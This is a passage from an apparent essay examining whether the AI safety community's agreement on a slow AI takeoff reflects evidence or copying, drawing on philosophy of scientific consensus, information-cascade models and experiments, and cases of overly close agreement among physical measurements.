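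The community seems to have some of the influence that Haas described. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, saw signs of it when a bipartisan group of US senators included a section on safeguarding against AI risks in their roadmap for AI policy. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* goes further, citing Ahmed and her colleagues for the claim that an epistemic culture drives much of today's research and policymaking. To establish that, someone would have to compare policymakers the community had advised with others it had not, as Haas's contributors did.

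People inside the field accept much of the description. According to *Building the field of AI safety*, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand did by 2025, with much of the growth coming from recruiting and training. *Now what?*, a post for people who want to help with this work, jokes about a "pyramid scheme" in which members double their impact by bringing in "two other people like me".

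Some insiders defend how close-knit the field is. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the independent researcher Alex Altair says it is much easier to work with people he knows than to vet strangers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he likens to three years in other fields. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center adds that people who expect AI to take off within two years may feel they have no time to write papers. If so, the people who expect the fastest takeoff have the strongest reason to skip outside review, and that belief may get less scrutiny as a result.

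Other insiders are more critical. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, reported in 2023 that one reason safety researchers outside academia gave for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Eric Drexler thinks the field shares an unexamined assumption that any sufficiently capable AI will resemble an animal-like agent, which he says "approaches dogma". If he is right, people on both sides of the takeoff debate may have inherited the same mistake.

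### When another person's agreement counts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how much one expert's agreement should add to our trust in another. Boaz Miller explains in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) that Goldman's answer depends on *causal independence*. A guru with a thousand unquestioning followers is no more credible than a guru with none. Their agreement would count only if they were more likely to agree with a true claim than with a false one.

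The evidential value of a colleague's agreement is again a likelihood ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a colleague endorses every claim the guru makes. The probability of endorsement is 1 whether the claim is true or false, so the ratio is 1 and the endorsement provides no evidence. A second colleague checks each claim and endorses all the true ones but only half of the false ones. The ratio is then 1/0.5, or 2, so this endorsement doubles the odds that the claim is true. Goldman therefore didn't expect experts to work in isolation. A person who hears an opinion and then thinks critically about it is already partly independent.

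Agreement among fully independent people would be very strong evidence. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet proved that if the members of a group judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each member has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three and about 98% of the time in a group of 101. But Miller notes in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* that it is hard to tell whether a real group meets either condition.

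Miller thinks causal independence is the wrong requirement. Discussion often improves people's conclusions, although it makes them less independent. Large research groups tend to do better because they divide up the work and rely on one another's results. Independence isn't enough either, because people who never meet can still form a belief by the same faulty method.

In 2003, Aviezer Tucker applied the test to groups instead of individuals. He argued that shared knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus if the group is uncoerced, large and *uniquely heterogeneous*. Soviet scientists' agreement with Trofim Lysenko's theory of biological adaptation was not a sign of knowledge, because those who did not support it risked the Gulag. A group is uniquely heterogeneous if no part of it shares another property, such as an ideology, an interest or a bias, that could explain its agreement.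 Tucker compared this to a controlled experiment, in which the subjects differ in everything except the factor under test. He wanted a large group because a few very different people might agree by chance.

Miriam Solomon had already given a reason to doubt this in *Social Empiricism* (2001). She called all the influences on a scientist's choice of theory *decision vectors*. Some are empirical, such as a theory's successful predictions, and others are not, such as pride, ideology or a taste for simple theories. She argued from historical cases that different non-empirical influences can happen to push people towards the same theory, so that they agree without sharing a bias. In her view, a consensus is justified only when one theory has all the empirical success, which is rare, and scientists should normally expect to disagree.

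Tucker replied that such coincidences are improbable. If five subgroups have unrelated biases, and each bias has a 50% chance of leading its subgroup to a particular view, the chance that all five reach that view is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If each bias has a 90% chance, the figure rises to 59%, but Tucker thought it implausible that biases would be so reliable.

Miller sides with Solomon and gives the example of stomach ulcers. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, scientists agreed that excess acid caused them. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with a bacterium and cured himself with antibiotics to show that the cause was bacterial, and he and Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize for their work. Miller finds that several unrelated factors supported the mistaken view. A prominent scientist had published what looked like a refutation of the bacterial theory in 1954. Physiologists thought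 the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. Drug companies could sell antacids to the same patients for years, whereas one course of antibiotics would end the treatment.

The case is less clear than Miller makes it. The physiologists were wrong, but they had a scientific reason for their belief. Paul Thagard, another philosopher, argues that the bacterial theory didn't offer a coherent explanation until the mid-1980s, in which case the profession was largely following the evidence. Kevin Zollman blames a combination of extreme opinions and rapid sharing of information. Neither considers the drug companies' interests or the scientists' status, and Miller thinks they should have.

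Miller also objects that Tucker counts only unanimous agreement as consensus. If each of 100 people has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, the chance that all of them accept it is about 0.6%, but the chance that at least 90 do is about 99%. That is a good reason not to demand unanimity, but it doesn't show that unrelated biases often produce near-unanimity, because in this example each person is already very likely to accept the claim. If each person's chance were 50%, it would be practically impossible for 90 of them to accept it. So Solomon's explanation works when the separate influences are strong, and an observer who invokes it has to show that they were.

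### Miller's conditions

Miller proposed a test for readers who cannot independently check whether a claim is true. They should ask whether knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement, which requires ruling out three other explanations.

*Veritic luck* is when people are right but could easily have been wrong. Someone who reads the time from a stopped watch that happens to show the correct hour has a true belief but doesn't know the time. *Epistemic misfortune* is when something systematically misleads people who have apparently good reasons for their view. The evidence may point the wrong way, or people may have a prejudice they are unlikely to notice however carefully they think. The scientists who blamed acid for ulcers are an example.

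In a *non-cognitive consensus*, people agree in public for reasons other than the truth of the claim. In 1956, for example, leading geneticists drafted a consensus statement on atomic radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences and hid their considerable disagreement about safe doses from the public. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim expertise on radiation safety, and thought that ordinary people coped badly with scientific uncertainty. Miller can count this as a consensus because he defines consensus as a position that members jointly accept as the group's, whatever they believe privately.

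He argues that knowledge is likely to be the best explanation for a consensus that meets three conditions, each a matter of degree.

*Social calibration* means that people who agree on a claim understand it in the same way and share standards for what counts as evidence for it. Governments reached a consensus on population policy in Cairo in 1994 partly by leaving terms such as "family planning" and "reproductive rights" open to interpretation, so their agreement was shallow. Physicists, by contrast, use the same mathematics for quantum mechanics but disagree about what the theory implies about reality, so Miller attributes knowledge to them only for the empirical content they all accept.

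*Apparent consilience of evidence* means that varied lines of evidence all seem to support the view, and that nobody has ignored or suppressed evidence against it. If a pattern shows up under several kinds of microscope, it is unlikely to be an artifact of any one instrument. Miller asks only that the evidence appear to converge, because scientists' methods for combining evidence can give different answers.

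*Social diversity* means that people with different backgrounds and interests hold the view. Suppose several kinds of study all indicate that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, but you then learn that tobacco companies supported every one. The evidence still appears to converge, but the companies' support now explains the consensus better than knowledge does. Miller concludes that social diversity is a separate requirement. It also offers some protection against biases that nobody has thought of.

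Jacob Stegenga disagrees. According to Miller's review, he thinks a community doesn't need social diversity if it assesses all the available evidence with rigorous methods, and that too much diversity makes assessments less disciplined. His approach may suit fields with strict methods, such as clinical trials, but it is less useful for takeoff, where researchers mostly reason from analogies and have no agreed procedure for weighing them.

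Miller's distinction between knowledge and mere agreement isn't quite the same as the distinction between evidence and fashion. Knowledge has to be at least approximately true, so if Thagard is right about ulcers, the profession's consensus was evidence-driven but wasn't knowledge. A fashion that happens to be correct is a case of veritic luck. Miller's conditions are still useful signs of an evidence-driven consensus, because a fashion is less likely than a response to evidence to lead varied people to agree precisely and for several separate reasons.

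### Whether slow takeoff meets the conditions

Gradualists did badly on social calibration at first because they used "slow" to mean different things. Part of their agreement therefore resembled the Cairo document. Christiano's test helped because people can apply it without agreeing on what would make growth accelerate, much as physicists can use the same mathematics without agreeing on its interpretation.

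By Miller's reasoning, the gradualists' agreement supports only what they all accepted, which is roughly that somewhat weaker AI will already have changed the world before the most powerful AI arrives. It doesn't support the claim that takeoff will last decades, because the gradualists agreed little about calendar time. Hanson, for example, forecast an economy that doubles every month. The agreement supports even the narrower claim only to the extent that people who called themselves gradualists meant this by the term.

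They did somewhat better on consilience. Hanson argued from the arrival of farming and industry, AI Impacts from the rarity of large jumps in technology, and Christiano from economic output. The AI Impacts page and Christiano's essay came out a day apart in 2018, so neither was probably prompted by the other, though earlier conversations may have influenced both. But much of this evidence depends on AI resembling earlier technologies. If it doesn't, the records of growth and of technology could both mislead people for the same reason. Measurements of how AI systems improve over time would be a more distinct line of evidence, because they depend less on that resemblance.

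Contrary evidence was available too, notably Yudkowsky's example of human evolution. AI Impacts published the exceptions it found to its own conclusion, which counts in favour of consilience, but the unresolved argument over evolution counts against it.

Outside checks might have exposed errors that these arguments share, but such checks seem to be rare in the field. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave acceptably. None cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim, though with so small a sample, the true share of papers that do could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten did substantively discuss their remaining risks or limitations. Navaie coded the papers alone and drew them from technical areas such as interpretability rather than from writing on takeoff.

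Gradualism looks weakest on social diversity, although the main evidence is indirect. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Beck Miller (not the philosopher Miller) collected 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 (Roytburg and Miller, 2026). They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety or on AI ethics, which deals mainly with present harms such as biased decisions. They then classified authors by the keywords in their papers and linked any two who had written together. Of these links, 83.1% joined two people from the same community, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the labels were random.

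The two communities are probably less separate than this suggests. The overall figure fits Roytburg and Miller's figures for safety authors (73.5%) and ethics authors (68.2%) if every link joins two safety authors, two ethics authors or one of each. In that case, they must have either left out authors who belong to both communities or assigned each of them to only one. By their own count, such authors make up 51% of those with at least two papers.

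They also emphasise that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the communities. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of this concentration comes from the general shape of the network. Their data on distance are better evidence of a divide. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

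Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship and didn't ask anyone about takeoff. They left out preprints and forum posts, where much of the argument took place, and their data begin in 2020, when the shift towards gradualism was well under way. Still, their results make it plausible that most gradualists in AI safety heard the arguments from people much like themselves. A view can spread easily through deference in such a group, but its members can also agree because they started with similar assumptions. This second possibility is an effect of *homophily*, the tendency of similar people to associate, and co-authorship data can't distinguish it from influence.

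Gradualists were a varied group, however. Hanson had held his view since 2008, well before gradualism was popular in AI safety, so he can't have been following that fashion. But people with different jobs may each have had their own reason to welcome gradualism. If those reasons were strong, Solomon's explanation would apply, and the variety of supporters would prove little. Converts who had reasons to resist gradualism would be stronger evidence. These might include staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded and where much of the early thinking centered on a sudden takeoff. If several of them had changed their minds soon after new evidence appeared, biases that happened to align would be a poor explanation.

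## Information cascades in theory and in the laboratory

Even converts who had reasons to resist gradualism may have copied one another, because people can copy without being biased or wanting to please. In 1992 economists published two independent models in which people who want only to be right end up disregarding their own evidence and following whoever spoke first. An *information cascade* is a run of people who do this. None of them adds new information, so the last person is following the first few, however many people come between them.

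Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, give the example of a paper submitted to one journal after another. The second journal's referee hears that the first journal rejected it. Because referees can't judge quality perfectly, that rejection should count somewhat against the paper. If the second journal also rejects it, the third referee has still more reason to reject it, although the second rejection may have been based partly on the first.

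### The basic model

Suppose a question has two possible answers, yes and no, and both are equally likely at the start. People answer one after another, and each can see all the earlier answers. Each also has a *private signal*, evidence that nobody else can see, which points to the true answer with probability *p*. Each person gives the answer that seems more likely, or tosses a coin if the two seem equally likely.

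If *p* = 0.6, each signal has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The first person has only a private signal, so the first answer reveals it. If the second person's signal agrees with that answer, the second person repeats it. If not, the two signals cancel out and the second person tosses a coin.

If the first two people both say yes, the third says yes whatever their own signal. The first yes multiplies the odds in favour of yes by 1.5. The second is weaker evidence because it may have come from the coin. The second person says yes with probability 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8 if the true answer is yes, and 0.4 + 0.6/2 = 0.7 if it is no, so the second yes multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. If the third person's own signal points to no, it divides the odds by 1.5, which leaves them at 8:7 in favour of yes.

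The fourth person can work this out, so they learn nothing from the third person's answer and face the same choice, as does everyone after them. If the first two people had disagreed, their signals would have cancelled out, and the third person would have chosen as though nobody had spoken.

To find how often a cascade is right, suppose the true answer is yes. The first two people both say yes with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. They both say no with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and they disagree with probability 0.24. When they disagree, the next pair faces the same probabilities. The eventual cascade is therefore right with probability

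0.48 / (0.48 + 0.28) ≈ 0.63

or, for any *p*,

*p*(1 + *p*) / 2(1 − *p* + *p*²).

Someone who had not heard the others' answers would be right 60% of the time. Hearing a thousand earlier answers raises that by only about three percentage points, while a majority vote among 101 independent people is right about 98% of the time. The group therefore uses very little of the evidence its members have. On average, a cascade starts after fewer than three people have answered, and the chance that ten people answer without starting one is below 0.1%.

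| One person alone is right | The eventual cascade is right | A majority of 101 independent people is right |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 84% |
| 60% | 63% | 98% |
| 75% | 81% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 94% | over 99.9% |

The figures depend a little on what people do when the evidence is balanced. If they follow their own signal instead of tossing a coin, the second answer becomes more informative and the 63% rises to 69%.

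### Why a cascade is fragile

In a cascade on yes, the public evidence is only the first two answers, which give odds of 1.5 × 1.14, or about 1.7 to 1. Those odds stay the same when another thousand people say yes.

Now suppose someone publishes a result that points to no, of a kind that is right only 54% of the time. This is weaker evidence than any one person's private signal, but it still divides the odds of yes by 0.54/0.46, or about 1.17. For a person whose own signal also points to no, the odds of yes fall to about 0.97, just below even. That person now says no, while a person with a yes signal still says yes. Answers reveal signals again, so the cascade is over. The group may then return to yes or settle on no.

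Occasional public news can correct a group's early mistakes. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated this effect for 1,000 people whose signals are right 75% of the time. The group ends up in the correct cascade 81% of the time without public news, 86% with an average of one public signal, and 98% with an average of ten.

An information cascade is as easy to break after a million followers as after one, while other kinds of conformity become harder to break as they spread. If a community punishes dissenters, for example, each new member adds to the pressure on the rest.

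Real cascades are hard to identify. In a New Mexico village with 84 growers, 60% had adopted a hybrid corn by 1947, two years after it arrived, but only 3% still used it in 1949. It yielded three times as much as the old seed, but the villagers decided that it tasted worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest this may have been a mistaken cascade that reversed. But anyone who had eaten the corn had good evidence about its taste, so the growers could have abandoned it just as quickly without having copied one another.

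### Probabilities, reasons and stronger signals

People lose so much information in this model because a yes or no doesn't show how strong the evidence is. If they state probabilities instead, the first person says 60% or 40%, depending on their signal. After a 60%, the second person says 69% with a yes signal and 50% with a no signal, so everyone can tell which signal they got. The evidence then accumulates, and people late in the sequence become almost certain of the truth.

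But the scale has to be fine enough. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of three decades of research, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) consider people who can state any probability up to 75%. Once the public evidence supports a probability well above 75%, everyone says 75% whatever their private signal, and learning stops. Labels such as "slow" and "fast" are coarser still. Christiano told readers more by putting the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three than he would have by calling himself a gradualist. To use his number fully, they also needed to know how much of it came from other people's opinions.

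Published reasons are more useful than published probabilities because readers can check them and notice when two people rely on the same evidence. But reading takes effort, and a cascade removes the incentive to make that effort. The third person in the example will say yes whatever the signal is, and so has no reason to find out. A long public argument protects a community from a cascade only if enough people read it before they take a position, because citing an essay without reading it has much the same effect as saying yes without giving reasons.

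It also matters who speaks first, and a community can do better when that person is slightly less accurate than the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader speaks first and is right 61% of the time, while everyone else is right 60% of the time. The second person does best to follow the leader even when their own private signal disagrees, and so does everyone after them, so the whole community is right 61% of the time. If the leader is right only 59% of the time, the second person relies on their own signal instead. More evidence then becomes public, and the eventual cascade is right about 66% of the time.

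A well-informed person who speaks late is less inclined to follow the others and can break a cascade, so it would be best for the least informed people to speak first. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen proved in 2000 that if private signals have no upper limit to their strength, a community eventually settles on the truth, because someone will have evidence strong enough to overturn a mistake. This may take a very long time. In the meantime, a long run of identical answers need not be a cascade, since any of those people might have dissented if their evidence had been stronger.

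### Reputation

In the models so far, people want only to be right. In 1990 the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modelled managers who also want to look competent. Such a manager may copy an earlier manager's choice to improve his reputation, even if his own evidence favours a different one.

One model of herding assumes that able people tend to agree because they see the same truth, while less able people are wrong in different ways. Suppose half of all forecasters are good and half are bad, and nobody, including the forecasters, knows which is which. Good forecasters all receive the same signal, while each bad one receives the result of its own coin toss. If two forecasters report their signals honestly and agree, the probability that the second one is good rises from 50% to 60%. If they disagree, it falls to 33%. The second forecaster therefore has a reason to agree with the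 first regardless of the signal they received, at least while the audience assumes that forecasts are honest. Being wrong also damages a forecaster's reputation less if others were wrong too.

This incentive is probably strongest where it takes a long time to find out who was right, as it does with AI takeoff, because until then people can judge a forecaster only by comparing forecasts.

Followers in a cascade sincerely believe what they say, because they have treated earlier answers as evidence. In reputational herding, people conform for the sake of their reputations and may privately believe the opposite of what they say. A private conversation or an anonymous survey could therefore reveal reputational herding, but not a cascade.

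### When less communication helps

Scientists gather new data as well as announcing answers in turn, and their beliefs affect which data they gather. Zollman, who partly blamed rapid sharing of information for the mistaken consensus on ulcers, studied this effect with a model that economists had developed for other purposes.

Each scientist in the model repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, which stand for two theories or treatments. In *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), the scientists know that machine A pays out half the time but don't know that B pays out slightly more often. Each scientist plays the machine that currently seems better, shares the results with neighbours in a network and updates by Bayes' rule. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) explains that unlucky early data can be enough to create a consensus on the worse theory.

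Scientists who lose faith in B stop testing it. If B succeeds 51% of the time, someone who tries it ten times still has about a 35% chance of four successes or fewer. If everyone hears about a run of bad luck at once, they may all give up on B and never collect the data that would correct the mistake. If each scientist talks to only two neighbours, bad results spread slowly and somebody is more likely to keep testing B. Zollman found that sparsely connected communities took longer to agree but settled on the better theory more often.

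This result is less general than it first seemed. In 2017, Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor varied the model's settings and found that limiting communication helped only in a narrow range where the problem was hard to learn, because the two machines were almost equally good, there were few scientists, and each batch of data was small. Outside that range, communities that shared everything did about as well and agreed sooner.

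Early research on AI risk fits the settings that favour less communication fairly well, since the field was small and had little data. But researchers could not run takeoffs to test their theories. They mostly exchanged arguments, whereas scientists in the model exchange only results, which *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) describes as "at least a very limited notion" of argument. One lesson from the model may still apply. If nearly everyone adopts gradualism, fewer people will look for evidence of a sudden jump, so the absence of such evidence from the literature will count less against one.

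### Experiments with people in a queue

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the basic model in the laboratory in 1997. Six participants took turns announcing a guess about which of two urns was in use. Before guessing, each privately saw one coloured ball drawn from that urn, which pointed to the right urn two-thirds of the time. Cascades formed much as the theory predicts, and Anderson and Holt thought their data supported it. But according to Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, participants with a contrary draw went against the cascade more than 25% of the time. Nearly 5% of those whose draw agreed with the cascade also went against it, which no rational account explains.

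A run of identical answers is also weaker evidence for cascade theory than it looks, since people who follow only their own signal will often produce one by chance. *Informational cascades in the laboratory* (Huck and Oechssler, 1999) reports an experiment designed to separate the two explanations. The rule "follow your own signal" explained participants' choices much better than Bayesian reasoning did.

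Goeree and colleagues ran longer experiments, with 322 sequences of 20 or 40 people. At least one cascade formed in every sequence, but in all but 25 somebody broke it. In 84% of the breaks, the person who dissented had a contrary signal, so later participants could learn from the dissent. When a cascade collapsed and a new one formed on the other answer, the change was more often from wrong to right than the reverse. In the basic model, a wrong cascade lasts until outside news arrives, but real groups seem to correct some of their own mistakes.

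People give extra weight to their own evidence. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments, which Overcoming Bias' *The Wisdom Of Others* counts as 29,923 decisions by 2,813 participants. He found that the average person contradicted a private signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2:1, although 1:1 would have been enough for a rational player. According to an earlier version of the paper, when participants would have done better to follow others, they earned little more than by choosing at random.

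That conclusion was too harsh, because the bias was real but moderate. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, pointed out that Weizsäcker had estimated the accuracy of the signals from the draws that happened to occur, although the experimenters had told participants the true figures. With the true figures and a largely overlapping set of 30,683 decisions, the average person went against their own signal once the probability that it was wrong reached 61%, or odds of about 1.6:1. Participants earned 87% of the best possible amount when they should have followed others, and 93% when they should have followed their own signal.

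Even a moderate bias toward one's own signal helps the group. In the earlier model with *p* = 0.6, if everyone needs odds of 1.6:1 before contradicting a private signal, two yes answers no longer outweigh a contrary signal by enough, so a cascade starts only when one answer leads by three. The eventual cascade is then right about 77% of the time, compared with 69% if people need only the slightest advantage and follow their own signal at ties. Each person makes slightly worse decisions, but those who come later have more evidence to learn from.

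Rewarding conformity can remove this protection. In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) replicated the basic experiment and added a version that paid participants for conforming, modelled on proceedings where people have an incentive to match one another's reports. They observed substantial cascades.

### Experiments with estimates and repeated guesses

People who discuss takeoff can change their minds, often more than once. Other experiments come closer to this.

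Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 people to estimate numerical answers to factual questions, then let them revise their estimates after seeing other people's. MindBlog's *Social influence undermines "The Wisdom of Crowds"* (2011) quotes their description of three effects. The estimates became less diverse, but the group's collective error did not shrink. The truth ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates, so an outsider relying on that range would have been misled. Participants also became more confident without becoming more accurate. This last effect matters most for an observer of a scientific field, who could easily mistake growing confidence for growing evidence.

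Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola reported a more favourable result in 2017. In their experiment, groups in which everyone had equal influence became more accurate after seeing one another's estimates, while groups built around one central person could become less accurate. The improvement may occur because people who start closer to the truth revise less, so their estimates pull the average towards it. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes giving more weight to people who resist influence for much the same reason.

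Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, tried to reconcile such findings by reanalysing four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that equal influence works better when the initial estimates are spread evenly around a centre, but that concentrated influence works better when a few estimates are extremely high. Suppose the true answer is 10, nine people say 10 and one says 1,000. The average is 109. If the estimate of one person chosen at random gets a third of the weight and the average gets the rest, the group's estimate falls to 76 in nine cases out of ten. Forecasts of how long takeoff will last could easily have this shape, since a few people may predict centuries. An influential figure therefore does not always make a group less accurate, although the group's agreement then contains less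 independent evidence.

*Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that most closely resembles a long debate. In it, 606 people guessed whether an urn contained mostly red or mostly green balls. The split was six to four, so each draw matched the majority color 60% of the time. Participants, usually in groups of eight, received a new draw and guessed again in each of 20 rounds. A correct guess in a randomly chosen round earned $20 and a wrong one earned $5.

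In one version, participants saw all the group's draws. In another, they also saw everyone's past guesses. The guesses contained no additional evidence about the urn, so perfectly rational players would have ignored them. But when people could see past guesses, correct guesses were about 5% more common and agreement was about 10% higher. Participants relied on others mainly when the numbers of red and green draws were close. They then chose the better-supported colour 79% of the time, compared with 73% when they saw only draws. Copying helped because some people count evidence better than others, and the rest could benefit from their guesses.

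So people who have all the evidence in front of them may still copy one another, and be more accurate as a result. Finding that gradualists had influenced one another would not show that evidence played little part in their views.

Other participants saw only their own draws and the group's guesses. They did better than people who saw only their own draws, and worse than people who saw everyone's draws. In this condition, groups of four learned as fast as groups of eight. Larger groups had an advantage only when everyone could see both draws and guesses, and they were then right about 10% more often.

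Imitation can also lead to worse decisions. Agranov and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Erik Eyster, Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker in which four people chose simultaneously in each period, after seeing the choices from previous periods. Each new group's choices partly repeated the same earlier ones, so a rational player had to subtract the repetition and sometimes go against the majority. Participants rarely did this and instead counted the same evidence several times. On average, they would have done much better by ignoring everyone else.

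### Which assumptions fit views on takeoff

As the model requires, most people in AI safety first thought hard about takeoff after Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano had taken public positions, because the field has grown many times over since 2017. Conclusions also spread more widely than the reasons for them. A newcomer can learn in a minute that a respected researcher expects a slow takeoff, but needs hours to read and assess the case for it.

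But the four early voices disagreed. In the basic model, two opposing answers cancel out and the next person relies on private evidence. A newcomer who heard both Yudkowsky and Hanson and respected them equally had little reason to follow either. A cascade towards gradualism would require newcomers to have heard mostly the gradualist side or to have trusted it more. Surveys can measure how far AI safety readers defer to particular people.

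The assumption of private signals fits the takeoff debate badly because most of the evidence is public, including the history of economic growth, AI Impacts' list of discontinuities and the performance of AI systems. People's private signals are mainly their judgements of how much this evidence matters. Unlike draws from an urn, these judgements aren't independent, since people with similar training may misjudge the same argument in the same way.

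People also speak more than once. Hanson and Yudkowsky, for example, argued at length in public and answered each other's objections. Such exchanges should make a lasting cascade much less likely among people who follow them closely, but they offer less protection to people who hear only the outcome. A community could therefore contain a core that responds to evidence and a much larger periphery that follows the core. The size of the periphery would then add almost nothing to the case for its view.

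### Three signatures of a cascade

In a cascade, the outcome depends on the order in which evidence arrives. Two yes signals followed by two no signals produce a cascade on yes, and the reverse order produces a cascade on no. People who have weighed all four signals should reach the same conclusion either way. We can't replay the takeoff debate with the arguments in a different order, but we can compare people who entered the field at different times. Someone who joined in 2015 probably met Bostrom's arguments first, and someone who joined in 2019 may have met Christiano's first. If people's views still differed by date of entry after they had all read the same works, that would be evidence that order affected their views. It wouldn't be conclusive, because each period may have attracted people who already leaned towards its prevailing view.

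A cascade can collapse after minor contrary news, whereas a consensus that rests on a great deal of evidence should change only in response to comparably strong evidence. The renewed interest in rapid takeoff by 2026 would therefore point to an earlier cascade only if minor news prompted it, because a large and unexpected advance in AI would also have changed the minds of people who had weighed the evidence carefully. A stable consensus does not necessarily rest on evidence either, since people who conform for the sake of their careers or reputations can keep doing so despite a good deal of contrary news.

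The third signature is a gap between what people say in public and what their own evidence suggests. In the model with *p* = 0.6, about 47% of the people in a cascade have a signal that points the other way, so a community that looks unanimous has almost evenly divided private evidence. Asking people what they believe won't reveal this, because followers sincerely believe the public answer. An observer has to ask for their *independent impression*, meaning what they would conclude from their own reasoning if they ignored whether others agree. Boğaçhan Çelen and Shachar Kariv (2004) took a related approach in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, measuring participants' beliefs as well as their choices. If gradualists had read and understood the arguments, their independent impressions should mostly have favoured gradualism too, whereas if they had followed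 the crowd, many would have reported a different view or no clear view of their own.

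## Signs of copying in forecasts, measurements and citation records

An experimenter can ask people for their impressions before they hear anyone else's, but an outside observer of a scientific field usually has to work from what its members published. Researchers have looked for traces of copying in physicists' measurements, economists' forecasts and doctors' citations. With the right data, an observer could apply some of their methods to views on AI takeoff.

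### Results that agree too closely

Teams that measure the same quantity independently should get results that scatter about as widely as their error bars imply. An error bar usually covers one standard error (1σ) in each direction, so if errors follow a bell curve, about a third of the bars should miss the true value. When far fewer miss, the teams may have let earlier results guide them. This can happen without cheating, because physicists keep looking for mistakes when a number surprises them but stop and publish once they get the number they expected.

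Measurements can agree closely and still be badly wrong. In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed measurements of the speed of light and recommended 299,776 km/s, give or take 4. The modern value is about 299,792, four error bars higher. Physicists in 1941 could not see this error, only that the measurements of the previous dozen years clustered near Birge's figure. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff examined the history of this and other constants in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986) and found that physicists had consistently reported error bars that were too small.

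Croft and Dailey (2011), in *On the measurement of cosmological parameters*, looked for similar problems in astronomy. They compared 637 measurements of 12 quantities that describe the universe, published between 1990 and 2010, with later values based largely on the WMAP satellite's map of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. The most striking case was dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. Of 28 measurements of its share of the universe's energy published since 2003, only two missed the later value by more than 1σ, when about nine should have. If the 28 were independent, the chance of two or fewer misses would be about 0.2%.

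But the measurements weren't independent. They came from about 11 groups, some of which may have used the same data or built the satellite's early results into their assumptions. If we count each group as one measurement, the chance of at most one miss in 11 is about 9%, which is unremarkable. Cautious cosmologists may also have made their error bars too wide. Croft and Dailey list these explanations alongside confirmation bias and don't choose between them.

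They also made a small mistake that exaggerates the problem elsewhere in their data. They expected accurate measurements to miss by 1σ on average, but the average miss for a bell curve is about 0.8σ. So some quantities that looked suspiciously accurate to them were about as accurate as they should have been. The mistake doesn't affect the count of two misses in 28.

Copying can also occur when results vary widely. For about twenty years, astronomers who measured the Hubble constant, the universe's rate of expansion, formed two camps. One got values near 50 km/s/Mpc and the other near 100, and most of their error bars excluded both the other camp's values and the eventual answer of about 70. Anyone who pooled the two camps' results would have seen wide scatter and missed any copying within each camp. Pooling the takeoff views of Yudkowsky's and Hanson's sympathisers would have the same effect.

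Cosmologists now often guard against this kind of influence by hiding the answer from themselves until the analysis is finished. *A blinded determination of H₀ from low-redshift Type Ia supernovae* (2017), which cites Croft and Dailey, added secret offsets to the most important quantities and subtracted them at the end. *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 Results* (2025) used a catalogue with altered galaxy shapes and also hid the final values. It lifted the blinding only after checking that the results fell within the range expected from 50 simulated data sets.

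If blind results scatter more widely than open ones obtained with similar data and methods, knowledge of the expected answer is the likely reason. The equivalent test for takeoff would be to collect numerical forecasts from some people before they see anyone else's and from similar people who have seen the others, and to ask everyone for a range as well as a best guess.

Without that comparison, close agreement about takeoff would reveal little about copying, because most of the evidence is public. Suppose 80% of the variance in each forecaster's error comes from evidence everyone has read, and 20% from the forecaster's own judgement. Even if nobody copies anyone, their forecasts will scatter less than half as widely as well-calibrated error bars imply (√0.2 ≈ 0.45).

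### Forecasts pulled towards the consensus

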